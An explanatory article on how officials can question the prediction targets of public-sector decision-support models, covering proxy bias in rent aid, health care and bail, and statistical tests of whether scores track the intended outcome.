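# Can Officials Question What a Predictive Model Treats as a Good Outcome? Human Oversight of AI Decision Support

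## What does a decision-support model assume?

A decision-support system is a computer system that gives a score, ranking or recommendation to a person who makes or signs a decision. Tax agencies use such systems to choose whom to audit, fire departments to choose which buildings to inspect, hospitals to flag patients who may have sepsis, and employment offices to pick out job seekers for extra help. Over 60% of the United States population lives in places where courts use a risk assessment tool to help decide whom to release before trial (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*).

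Most decision-support systems contain a predictive model, a formula that developers fit to records of past cases and then apply to new ones. Laws and agency rules often require a person to look at the result before anyone acts on it. That person may well catch a prediction that looks wrong, but it is harder to catch a wrong purpose, because the purpose was built into the model long before the case came up for review.

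### From past cases to an action

Developers start with a file of past cases. Each row describes a person, household or building by its features, which are facts the agency knew at the time, such as age, rent owed or earlier court cases. Another column records what happened next, and this is the target variable, the outcome the model learns to predict. The records often lack the outcome that matters, so developers use a recorded one as a proxy.

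As Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021) explain in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, "algorithm" can mean either the procedure for learning from data or the model it produces. The learning procedure needs an objective, a quantity to make as large or as small as possible. In training, this is usually a loss function, which measures how far the predictions are from the recorded outcomes. With squared error, for example, a household that faced eviction is recorded as 1. If the model gave it a probability of 0.2, it adds (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 to the loss; a prediction of 0.9 would have added only 0.01. The computer adjusts the numbers inside the model until the total loss over all past cases stops falling, but a harm that nobody recorded adds nothing to that total, however serious it was.

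The model estimates R(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability of the outcome Y for a case with features x. To act on this estimate, the agency needs a threshold t, and it flags the cases for which R(x) is greater than t. Liu and colleagues give two usual origins for t. It can come from the budget, in which case the agency in effect ranks everybody and works down the list until the money runs out, or from a judgement about how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case.

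The human services department in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, can give rental assistance to about 100 people a month. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a model developed with the department to choose them from tenants who have a recent eviction filing and are not currently homeless. The data include roughly 7,000 features for each tenant, drawn from court, health and welfare records, and the target is use of homelessness services within the next 12 months. The researchers trained over 5,000 variants and used each to select the 100 tenants with the highest scores. In tests on past data, about 20 of the 100 tenants selected by the best variants went on to use those services, compared with 2 under random selection and 3 under an approximation of the county's first-come-first-served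 list. Ranking tenants by how recently they had last been homeless, which a clerk could do by hand, found 15 and so achieved most of the model's gain over the waiting list.

### The rent-aid example

The rent-aid example, a simpler case with invented figures, makes the assumptions easier to see. A city that wants to prevent homelessness receives applications for rent help from 1,000 households and can pay for 100. Its records of homelessness are incomplete, but the local court logs every eviction filing (a landlord's request that the court remove a tenant), so the developer trained the model to predict which applicants would face a filing within a year.

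Without help, 140 of the households would face a filing. Of those, 40 would become homeless, and the other 100 would settle with the landlord or find somewhere else to live. Another 50 households would become homeless without a filing, for instance because they leave when the landlord tells them to. The remaining 810 would face neither a filing nor homelessness. In total, 90 households would become homeless, and a perfect prediction of the target variable would flag 40 of them. A caseworker gets the list of applicants with a score beside each name and approves the 100 awards.

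### Goal, data and use

The people who build and buy a decision-support model make many assumptions, often without writing them down. Some are about the goal, meaning what the model predicts and how much each kind of error counts. Others are about the data, meaning whose past cases are included and which rules the agency followed in handling them. The rest are about use, most importantly that acting on the score makes things better.

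*Bridging the Gap*, a survey by Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues (2023), lists five sources of mismatch between models and public decisions, which fit the division between goals and data fairly well. Two concern the goal. Label bias, also known as target variable bias, is a systematic gap between the recorded outcome and the one the decision should serve. Competing objectives arise when an agency wants, say, both to save money and to be fair, but its model predicts a single quantity. Two others concern the data. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the cases at hand, and past decisions also affect what the records contain. The fifth is the human in the loop, since the effect of a prediction depends on what people do with it.

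Assumptions about the goal can look like technical details. Santa Clara County in California has a tool that predicts which homeless people will become high-cost users of public services, so that the county can house them first. High cost may well go with high need, but Levy and colleagues point out that the tool could rank young people too low, because they cost little now and may suffer more over the years. If officials don't decide beforehand whether cost is the right basis for priority, developers make that decision when they choose the outcome to predict. The origins of thresholds can be just as obscure. Liu and colleagues note that a table for turning scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a US pretrial tool, into recommendations has circulated widely, and that it is unclear how its cut-offs were chosen.

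Assumptions about the data are hard to verify. Allegheny County's records come from years in which some tenants received rent help. A tenant who stayed out of a shelter because the county paid the arrears looks in those records like a tenant who was never at much risk. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe the same problem in employment offices. If one group of job seekers used to get priority for support, a model will probably underestimate that group's risk once the support goes elsewhere. Data can also cover some groups less fully than others. Another Allegheny tool, for screening reports of child abuse, drew on records from welfare offices, public health insurance and the county jail, which contained far less information about families who could afford private services.

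Accuracy figures are least useful for checking the assumption about use. A household has outcome Y(0) without help and Y(1) with it. Risk is the expected value of Y(0), and the treatment effect is the expected difference between Y(1) and Y(0). Suppose one applicant household has a 60% chance of homelessness without help and 55% with it, because its debts far exceed the grant, while another's chance falls from 30% to 5%. A ranking by risk puts the heavily indebted household first, although the grant would reduce the other household's chance of homelessness by five times as much.

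Predicting risk is sometimes enough to guide a decision. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues give the example of hip and knee replacements. A patient who will probably die within the year will not live long enough to benefit, and the operation hardly changes the risk of death after the first month. A mortality prediction can therefore identify patients who should not have the operation, but not which of the others would gain most. Risk may also be the right basis on moral grounds, but somebody has to decide that the worst-off should come first whatever the grant achieves, which is a defensible position for a city to take.

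The evidence that rent assistance prevents homelessness is encouraging but incomplete. Vajiac and colleagues cite a Chicago study in which people who called for assistance when funds were available were 76% less likely to become homeless over the next six months than people who called when there were none. That average across callers does not establish that the tenants with the highest scores gain the most, and the Allegheny researchers were planning a randomised trial to find out how well assistance works for the tenants their model selects. Mashiat, DiChristofano and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Eviction Prediction* that evaluations in eviction research usually measure predictive accuracy, although the purpose is to keep households stably housed. Results from education show why the distinction matters. A randomised trial at Georgia State University found that a data-driven advising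 programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, while an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested weak or no effects.

### Who could check

Several people handle a model between its design and a decision, and they can see different parts of it.

| | Goal | Data | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | Can compare the target with other recorded outcomes, but has no authority to choose the policy | Can inspect the file, but needs staff who remember the old rules | Can estimate effects if the records show who received help |
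| Purchaser | Can require the vendor to state the target and the error weights | Can ask where the data came from and demand a local test | Can make a trial a condition of the contract |
| Senior official | Can set the goal, or change it | Can have staff explain which rules have changed | Can order a trial or end the programme |
| Caseworker | Can object if somebody discloses the target | Can spot cases that look odd, but does not see the training file | Sees what happens to clients, but not what would have happened otherwise |
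| Auditor | Can compare the target with the law or the stated policy | Can test the data, given access | Can compare outcomes, given records of helped and unhelped people |

Practice falls well short of what the table describes. Data scientists are best placed to inspect the file, but Levy and colleagues warn that once officials hand a problem to quantitative experts, the experts may not see it as their job to ask whether the problem is the right one. They cite the RAND Corporation's work on fire department closures in New York. Deaths and property damage were rare and depended on much besides the fire service, so the analysts modelled response time instead, an imperfect proxy for putting out fires. Lieutenants recorded the times with stopwatches, and some firefighters fudged them. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues conclude that such design choices need policymakers and subject experts as well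 as the developer.

Purchasers depend on what vendors choose to disclose. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed copies of a fact sheet that a coalition of US state and local governments asks AI vendors to fill in. Twenty-two gave little or no relevant information about training data; one vendor wrote only that its model had learned from "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one included no performance results. Vendors did much better at describing what their product was for, with 16 earning the top mark. The sample includes chatbots and permit-review software as well as scoring tools, and vendors may tell a serious buyer more in private than they put in a voluntary form. Still, a city that relied on the form would usually learn the model's intended use but little about whether the model suits that use.

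Even a well-informed buyer may not consult the right people before a purchase. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) describes one city where departments such as the police could buy technology without consulting the IT department, so a specialist who would have had doubts might never hear of the purchase. In another city, every employee had to request an IT review before buying software.

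Only senior officials can change the goal or refuse the model. Whether they use this authority depends partly on whether anyone presents the choice to them as a policy question. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, propose a series of questions for this purpose, about whether the predictive task is legitimate and whether the data suit it. Auditors could ask the same questions afterwards if they can get the records. But vendors sometimes claim that the data and design are trade secrets, and the agency may not have the documents itself.

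### What the caseworker sees

A human-in-the-loop arrangement requires a person to approve or decide each case. An override is a decision by that person that departs from the system's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. Researchers have also found the opposite, algorithm aversion, which is a reluctance to follow a model's advice. These terms describe what a person does with a score, but not how much the person could have known, which for a caseworker is often very little.

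A score shown on its own can mislead even about the prediction itself. Levy and colleagues cite a validation study of a pretrial tool with scores from 1 to 6. About 90% of defendants with the lowest score appeared in court, as did about 70% of those with the highest. A judge who sees only a 6 might wrongly suppose that most such defendants fail to appear.

In the rent-aid example, suppose the caseworker knows that a family with a low score will move out as soon as the landlord asks. If the screen labels the score "risk of eviction filing", she can see that it does not cover this family's trouble, and override it. If the label is "housing risk", she may reasonably assume that the model already takes such families into account, and defer to it. She can catch a rent debt that was entered twice by checking the case file, because that error makes the prediction wrong. But the family's low score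 correctly predicts the target variable. No filing will come, so a later accuracy check will count the case as a success.

The official cannot tell from the score which years the training cases came from, or whether the rules for rent help have changed since. She also cannot judge the grant's effect from her own clients, because she never sees how the same households would have fared without it. Overriding the score can help one family, but the next list will still come from the same model with the same target.

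## How does the choice of prediction target define a good outcome?

Suppose the developer in the rent-aid example builds a perfect model. All 140 households that would face an eviction filing get the top score, and the other 860 applicants get the bottom one. The city has only 100 grants, so it draws lots among the 140. Of those households, 40 would become homeless without aid, and the draw reaches about 29 of them on average (100/140 × 40). The other 71 grants go to households that would have avoided homelessness anyway, and about 61 of the 90 households that would become homeless without aid get nothing.

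Higher accuracy cannot fix this, because the model already predicts filings perfectly. A mediocre model of homelessness would do better. Even if only 35 of its 100 highest-scoring households were going to become homeless, it would reach six more such households than the perfect model of filings. A lottery among all 1,000 applicants would reach only 9. A model with a poor target can therefore look like a clear success to a city that compares it with a lottery.

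A city might also reasonably want to prevent filings for their own sake, for example because landlords turn away tenants with a court record. For that purpose, the perfect model wastes no grants. The data and scores are the same in both cases, and only the city's reason for giving rent help differs. The developer chose filings because the court logs every one, and that choice settled a policy question, whether or not anyone at the city noticed.

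### Health spending and health need

The best-known real case comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial tool that helps choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses a dedicated team of nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals and insurers rely on risk scores to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, tools of this type cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

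Ideally, a hospital would give the places to the patients who would benefit most. That benefit is hard to estimate, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest need would benefit most, and try to predict need instead. Insurance records contain bills but no direct measure of need, and the manufacturer trained the tool to predict each patient's total medical costs over the coming year.

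The researchers obtained scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, together with the tool's inputs, which did not include race, and the patients' later health records. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their doctor background information and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

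Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients. They also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function. But the two groups had similar costs. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. An auditor who checked the tool only against its target, cost, would have found little wrong with it.

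Both results hold because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport, work and childcare, to Black patients' lower trust in the health system, and to the way some doctors treat them. Spending measures the care people received, so predicting it more accurately would have reproduced the gap more closely.

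The researchers ran a simulation to see how many places were at stake. They replaced a White patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient from below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients put forward automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation measures the size of the disparity by one count of illness, and no hospital had a working tool that achieved the higher share.

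To see what a different target would do, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up in the year. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Target variable | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
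|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own target and acceptably on the others. The differences in accuracy are modest, but the Black share of the group nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom row.

A hospital could defend predicting total cost, avoidable cost or chronic conditions. Total cost makes sense if the programme exists to save money, and it was the industry's usual measure. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care-management programmes don't lower every kind of spending. They mainly prevent the sudden crises that put people in hospital, while spending on primary care and help at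 home goes up, which is a reason to predict avoidable cost. A hospital that sees the programme as a way to manage long-term illness has reason to predict chronic conditions. The hospital can use statistics to compare the consequences of each choice, but it still has to decide what the programme is for.

The study also shows how much the doctors corrected. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9%. These figures measure the doctors' judgement only roughly, because enrolment also depended on administrative matters such as which clinic a patient attended. Still, doctors with access to the patients' records closed only a small part of the gap. A doctor considers one patient at a time, and the pattern appears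 only when somebody compares thousands of patients with equal scores.

After finishing their work, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. In that sample, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the features and training method but changed the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758, and they began working on a version for a future release.

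Some of that improvement is built in, since the new target includes health and the test measures health. The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for health. A condition usually enters the record when a doctor diagnoses it, so people who see doctors less often may look healthier than they are. If that applies to Black patients, the study probably understates the gap. None of the three targets measures how much a patient would gain from the programme, which is what the hospital originally wanted to know.

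### Five sources of target variable bias

Spending was a poor measure of need, but a target can go wrong in other ways. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sets out these problems by separating two steps in building a model. Y* is the outcome that decision-makers care about, and Y is the recorded outcome. In the measurement step, developers decide how Y, perhaps combined with other records, will stand in for Y*. In the prediction step, they fit a model that estimates this stand-in from the features.

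Developers can test the prediction step on cases they kept out of training, but they cannot test the measurement step this way because no file contains Y*. An accuracy figure therefore covers only the prediction step. Many developers never write the measurement step down, but a developer who uses rearrest (Y) to predict reoffending (Y*), for instance, is already claiming that the two are the same.

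The paper identifies five sources of target variable bias. The examples here are simplified.

| Source | How it arises | Policy example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The recorded outcome differs systematically from the one that matters | A court predicts rearrest in place of reoffending, although police patrol some districts more heavily than others |
| Intervention effects | Earlier decisions changed the outcome | Pupils who passed because their school gave them tutoring look low-risk in the records |
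| Selective labels | The agency sees an outcome only after one of the possible decisions | A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge released that defendant |
| Selection bias | Earlier decision-makers treated some groups differently from others | Judges rarely released members of one group, so the model has few outcomes for them and predicts them less well |
| Confounding | Something missing from the file influenced both the decision and the outcome | A child-protection worker closed a case after hearing on the phone that a grandmother had moved in, and did not record it |

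Outcome measurement error can affect any model. The other four arise only where a decision can change the outcome or determine whether anyone records it. They don't affect a model that estimates the nutrients in a meal, for example, because the meal stays the same whatever anyone decides. Government agencies usually act to change what happens to people, so they should expect all five.

The sources also compound one another. If judges used to detain most defendants from one district, the court has outcomes only for the few they released, whom they considered unusually safe. If the judges relied on something they saw in the courtroom, statisticians cannot fully correct for this selection using the case files alone. Even for the defendants who were released, rearrest is a doubtful measure of reoffending.

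### The pneumonia model

A target can mislead even when every entry in the records is correct. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes a case from 1995. Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was on a team building models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. The target was death. Caruana's neural network predicted it well, with an AUC of 0.86, meaning that when a patient who died was paired at random with one who survived, the model gave the patient who died the higher risk in 86% of such pairs.

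Another learning program used the same data and expressed its results as rules. One strange rule was that having asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death. When the computer scientists asked physicians about it, they learned the likely cause. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept many of them alive. A hospital that used the predictions to choose whom to admit would have given asthma patients low priority and withheld the care that had made them appear to be at low risk.

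Better data on deaths would not have helped, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 15 of every 100 pneumonia patients with asthma would die under ordinary care, but they get intensive care and only 5 die. Of every 100 pneumonia patients without asthma, who get ordinary care, 10 die. The records correctly show death rates of 5% and 10%, so a perfect model of those records would rank the asthma patients as lower risk, even though they would be at higher risk if both groups got the same care.

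Tal calls this target specification bias, a mismatch between the outcome decision-makers define and the one the training labels record. The physicians wanted to know how likely each patient was to die if everyone received the same care, but the labels recorded who died after doctors had tailored care to each patient. This overlaps with the intervention effects in the table, but Tal emphasizes how the outcome is defined. Decision-makers usually want to know what would happen under some stated condition, and a dataset contains only actual outcomes.

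An official who says "predict who is at risk" has not fully specified the target, since the risk could be the risk without any help, with the standard service or with the most intensive one. Records of tenants and job seekers whom an agency has already helped mislead a model because they show outcomes after that help. The better the agency's caseworkers were at spotting urgent cases, the lower the model will score the next urgent case.

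In other cases the labels reflect a failing in past practice. Tal discusses models that screen for skin cancer, whose labels come from pathologists' biopsy results. Even if the biopsies are very reliable, early cases among Black patients may be missing from the data, because doctors in the United States typically diagnose these patients at a later stage of the disease. A doctor deciding whether to order a test wants to know what a timely examination would find, but a model trained on past diagnoses estimates what past practice would have found.

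### When more data makes decisions worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that adding a feature can make a model worse at predicting the outcome of interest when its target is only a proxy for that outcome. Developers often respond to doubts about a model by adding features, on the assumption that each one will either improve the predictions or do no harm.

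Their main example is arrest as a proxy for crime, which an invented case can illustrate. In each of two districts, 50 residents offend every year and 50 never do. Police catch 80% of offenders in the heavily patrolled district and 20% in the other. The heavily patrolled district therefore has 60 residents who were not arrested last year, including 10 offenders. The other has 90, including 40 offenders. This year the police will arrest 8 of the 60 (13%) and 8 of the 90 (9%).

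A model that includes the district as a feature therefore gives the higher score to people in the heavily patrolled district who have no arrest. That is correct as a prediction of arrest, but only 17% of these people will offend, compared with 44% of those with no arrest in the other district. Without the district, the model would predict arrests slightly less well, but it would give both groups the same score instead of ranking the safer group as more dangerous.

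Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general result. Let X be the features already in the model and Z an extra one. Measure a model's error as the average squared difference between its prediction and the true outcome Y*. Then

error with Z − error without Z = V − 2C

V is the additional variation in the recorded outcome Y that Z explains, and it is never negative. C is the average covariance, among cases with the same X, between the larger model's prediction and the true outcome Y*. It is positive if the predictions that include Z tend to be higher where Y* is higher. Adding Z helps only if C is greater than half of V. If C is zero or negative, as it is in the two districts, adding Z cannot help, and it does harm whenever it changes the predictions. The developer can calculate V from the data, but calculating C requires Y*, which nobody has recorded.

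For that reason, the result does not give developers a mechanical way to prune features. The researchers took 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county, with real data on later arrests, and simulated offending under a range of assumptions. The model without neighbourhood did better when they assumed that, among people of the same age and arrest record, those arrested in heavily policed areas offended less than others. The model with neighbourhood did better when they assumed the opposite and made the difference large enough. Somebody who knows how the police work has to judge which assumption is more plausible. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise, the usual advice holds and more features generally help.

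They also returned to the care-management case, using the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, an artificial copy of the patient records made to protect privacy. They trained two models to predict future cost. One used all 150 predictors, and the other used only the 128 that measured current health, leaving out past spending and demographic details. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. For every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more of these patients and more Black patients. The hospital could therefore have improved its choices somewhat even if cost had been the only target it could use.

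Allegheny County's rent-assistance model, which uses thousands of features, could have the same problem. It predicts use of homelessness services, so someone who sleeps in a car and never contacts a shelter counts as a good outcome. Whether any feature lowers such people's priority depends on who uses shelters and who avoids them, and caseworkers and outreach staff may know that better than the developers do.

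### Omitted payoffs

Each target so far has been a faulty measure of a single thing. When an agency has competing objectives, a model can also predict one of them perfectly and leave out the rest. Researchers call this problem omitted payoffs, and Guerdan and colleagues cite Kleinberg and colleagues' work on bail as one source of the idea.

Two defendants might each have a 20% chance of missing their court date. One looks after two small children and would lose her job after a week in jail, while the other has no dependants and no job. A model that predicts court appearance correctly gives them the same score. If appearance is all that matters, a judge who releases only the mother because detention would do her more harm looks inconsistent. Guerdan and colleagues report a similar argument by Green and Chen, that better risk predictions do not necessarily make better policy when a defendant's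 liberty is also at stake. A separate question is how to weigh the errors, such as how many missed hearings would justify a needless week in jail.

Omitted payoffs make overrides harder to evaluate. If the court later grades its judges by missed hearings, it will count a release for the sake of the children as a mistake whenever the defendant fails to appear. But a judge could defend nearly any override, even a detention motivated by prejudice, by claiming to have weighed things that the model leaves out. The court can't distinguish these cases by the pattern of overrides alone, so it needs to know the judges' reasons and to have said beforehand which reasons are acceptable.

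Laboratory research had given little help with this when Guerdan and colleagues reviewed it in 2023. They extended an earlier survey of experiments in which people made decisions with a model's help, and found 72 that dealt with predictions. The designs of 66 relied on the assumptions that the recorded outcome was the one that mattered, that the person and the model had the same information, and that the decision had no effect on the outcome. In one experiment, people estimated the number of jellybeans in a picture, which is a matter of fact that no decision changes.

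Of the remaining six, only two dealt with omitted payoffs, one dealt with measurement error, and none varied intervention effects. The reviewers also found no experiment that tried to distinguish algorithm aversion from justified doubt about a model with the wrong target. When a study from that period reports that people overrode a model "too often", it nearly always means that they scored worse on the recorded outcome.

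### How data scientists choose a target

Developers choosing a target ask which recorded outcome comes closest to the goal, but they weigh that question against several others. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how they had chosen targets in past projects, and gave them an invented case to work through. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with whatever materials are at hand.

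The interviewees weighed five criteria when choosing a target: validity (how well the target captures what they meant to measure), predictive performance, simplicity, portability (whether the same target would work at another school or clinic) and the resources needed to build and maintain the model. They tended to be most flexible about validity. One data scientist would go ahead with a project only if the model reached an AUC of 0.7, but nobody described a comparable cut-off for validity. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that this is because predictive performance is a single number, whereas judging validity requires several kinds of evidence.

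One interviewee tried to predict complications of diabetes, starting with heart disease. When that proved hard, the interviewee switched to kidney function, which was closely related to laboratory measurements already in the data. The features and the target then overlapped so much that it was unclear whether the model had predicted anything. The project was only meant to demonstrate a method, and the interviewee would have worried more about the overlap in a clinic. If a public agency's developers made a similar switch, they would change who gets the service, and the official who approved the original target might never hear of it.

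Teams can also choose a simple target over a more valid one. A data scientist at an education company tried to measure pupils' engagement by combining several outcomes. When the result suggested that their new features had not worked, engineers and product managers distrusted it, so the data scientist used a single outcome that they regarded as "hard data". Another team, working on an automated essay grader, adopted the measure of accuracy most common in the literature. The model that did best by that measure almost never gave the top mark, and some pupils submitted an essay dozens of times trying to get it. The team switched to a measure that gave pupils some chance of a perfect score.

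Some of the improvised targets contain a debatable view of people. One interviewee wanted to predict the "academic work ethic" of first-year university students and defined it as the gap between their school grades and the grades that their test scores would suggest. Students with lower grades than expected counted as having a poor work ethic. The definition had some support, since work ethic scores matched later drop-out fairly well and students with low scores seemed more willing to copy homework. But a student who spent the evenings caring for a sick parent could have the same gap, and an adviser who sees only the label "work ethic" has no reason to think of that.

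Working with the data is often how people discover that a target is bad, and it sometimes leads them to a better one, so Guerdan and colleagues do not conclude that data scientists should fix the target before they look at the data. They warn of standard erosion, in which a team lowers its demands on validity a little with each revision. They suggest that teams set a minimum for each criterion at the start, which would also give them grounds to stop. Their sample was small, came from their own professional networks, and included nobody who was choosing a target for a welfare office or a court. But welfare offices and courts also depend on records collected for other purposes, so the same pressures probably apply.

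Only one of the 15 described giving up a project because of a flaw in the target data. The model was meant to flag patients in a general clinic who might have coeliac disease, and it predicted test results well. But only patients who had looked ill enough for a doctor to order a test had results, and the clinic meant to use the model on everyone who came in. The team considered several workarounds, but none seemed feasible. The project had strong support and was well on its way to completion. The data scientist had spotted the problem largely because of a personal interest in biostatistics.

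## How can officials test whether a model tracks the outcome they care about?

An accuracy figure can't show that a model has the wrong target, so someone has to compare the scores with other evidence. Which tests an agency can run depends on what it has access to. Two useful tests need only the scores and later facts about the same people. Retraining the model on a different target also requires the training data, and working out what drives the scores requires the model itself.

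### Equal scores, different outcomes

The simplest test is to take people with the same score and compare them on an outcome other than the target variable. Suppose the city in the rent-aid example has the perfect model of eviction filings. The city scores all 1,000 applicants before it has any money to give, and a year later its staff phone every household to ask what happened. They split the results by whether the household had a lease.

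| | Households | High score (filing) | Low score (no filing) | Low-score households that became homeless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lease | 600 | 120 | 480 | 0 |
| No lease | 400 | 20 | 380 | 50 (13%) |

Checking the model against its target reveals no error, because no low-score household in either row faced a filing. But 13% of the low-score households without a lease were homeless, compared with none of those with one. Households without a lease tend to leave when the landlord tells them to. The city could detect this difference by phoning a sample of 100 low-score households from each row. It would find about 13 homeless households in one sample and none in the other, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

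*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) turns the comparison from the health-spending study into a general method. Staff write down the ideal target, which is what the model should predict given the decision it informs, and then find out what it actually predicts. This can be hard, because the people who use a tool may know only that it predicts "risk". Staff then sort people into bins by score, average the ideal target within each bin separately for each group, and plot the averages with their margins of error. If the lines for two groups lie apart, the same score corresponds to a different average value of the ideal target in each group.

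To run this test, officials need a measure of the outcome they care about, and they usually don't have one. Obermeyer and colleagues advise using several imperfect measures. At one hospital, they worried that the emergency department's triage rule, which relies partly on how many resources a patient will probably use, was missing urgent cases. They asked emergency doctors and nurses to list the conditions they would least want to miss, then translated the list into diagnoses and laboratory results that the hospital already recorded. By this measure, the rule caught critical conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients.

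The second outcome is most convincing when it comes from outside the agency. Allegheny County's tool for screening reports of child abuse predicts whether a child will end up in foster care, which depends on the county's own decisions. In *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2020) linked the tool's scores to records from a Pittsburgh children's hospital. The hospital treated 2.0 per 1,000 high-score children for abuse-related injuries, compared with 0.2 per 1,000 low-score children, according to Contemporary Pediatrics, *Using maltreatment to predict hospitalization for injury rate*. The scores had no link with cancer, which maltreatment doesn't cause, so the gap probably doesn't come from high-score families using the hospital more.

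That is decent evidence that the scores track harm to children, not only the county's own habits. But it covers only the small part of maltreatment that puts a child in hospital, and scores that work well on average can still work differently across groups. Vaithianathan and colleagues found the score particularly sensitive to the risk facing White children, and suggested that the child protection system may be under-protecting them.

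An equal-score comparison also depends on choosing the right groups. If nobody had thought to split the households by lease, the city might have compared men with women, found no gap, and ended the test. Caseworkers may be the only people who know which split to try.

### Ruling out the wrong target

The cancer check is an example of falsification, which means naming a result that should not appear if a claim is true and then looking for it. Coston (2026) turns this idea into a statistical test for models that predict yes-or-no outcomes in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. Discriminant validity, a term from psychology, means that a measure does not capture something else instead of what it is meant to measure. A depression questionnaire that mainly picks out people with anxiety lacks discriminant validity.

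The test has five steps.

1. The tester names at least one permissible proxy, a recorded outcome that reasonably stands in for the goal, and an impermissible proxy, something the model should not be predicting, such as race.
2. The tester collects the score, the permissible outcomes and the impermissible one for each person. The model's code and features are not necessary.
3. Using cases set aside for the purpose, the tester converts the score into a probability separately for each outcome. The method, known as Platt scaling, fits a curve from scores to probabilities.
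4. On the remaining cases, the tester calculates each person's loss for each outcome, using squared error or a similar measure.
5. The tester then checks the losses against a null hypothesis, the assumption that the evidence has to overturn. Here it is that the model predicts the impermissible proxy at least as well as a permissible one, or E[loss, impermissible] ≤ E[loss, permissible].

If there is only one permissible proxy, the tester calculates the difference between each person's losses on the permissible and impermissible proxies, then applies a standard test to the differences. If there are several, the tester ranks each person's losses from smallest to largest and compares the impermissible proxy's average rank with what random shuffling would produce. If results this strong would be rare under the null hypothesis, the tester rejects it and concludes that the model predicts the permissible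 outcomes better. Anyone who tests several models or proxies has to meet a stricter standard, because repeated attempts make it more likely that one will pass by chance.

If the test fails to reject the hypothesis that the model tracks the wrong thing, the result is inconclusive. The hypothesis may be true, or the sample may be too small to show that it's false. Coston recommends getting more data first and, if the result persists, reconsidering the choice of target and whether the task suits prediction at all. Adjusting the model until it passes would defeat the purpose of the test.

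Her main case is a model that uses admission test scores and college grades to predict whether law students will earn above-median first-year grades. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for 2.4%. It failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students. A second model, trained to hide race, also failed.

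The 91% figure needs careful interpretation because loss also depends on how common an outcome is. Since 93% of the students are White, giving every student a 93% chance of being White would produce an average squared error of only 0.065 (0.93 × 0.07). Giving every student a 50% chance of above-median grades would produce an error of 0.25. Race would therefore probably have come first for most students even if the scores contained no information about it. The AUC is better evidence for concern because it does not depend on how common an outcome is. It is 0.89 for race and 0.63 for the first-year grades that the model was built to predict.

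Coston reports that both models would have easily passed the test for race without the third step, recalibration. She sees this as a reason to recalibrate, since raw scores can contain information about race without resembling a probability of being White. That is fair, but an agency should also compare each loss with the loss from predicting the average for everyone.

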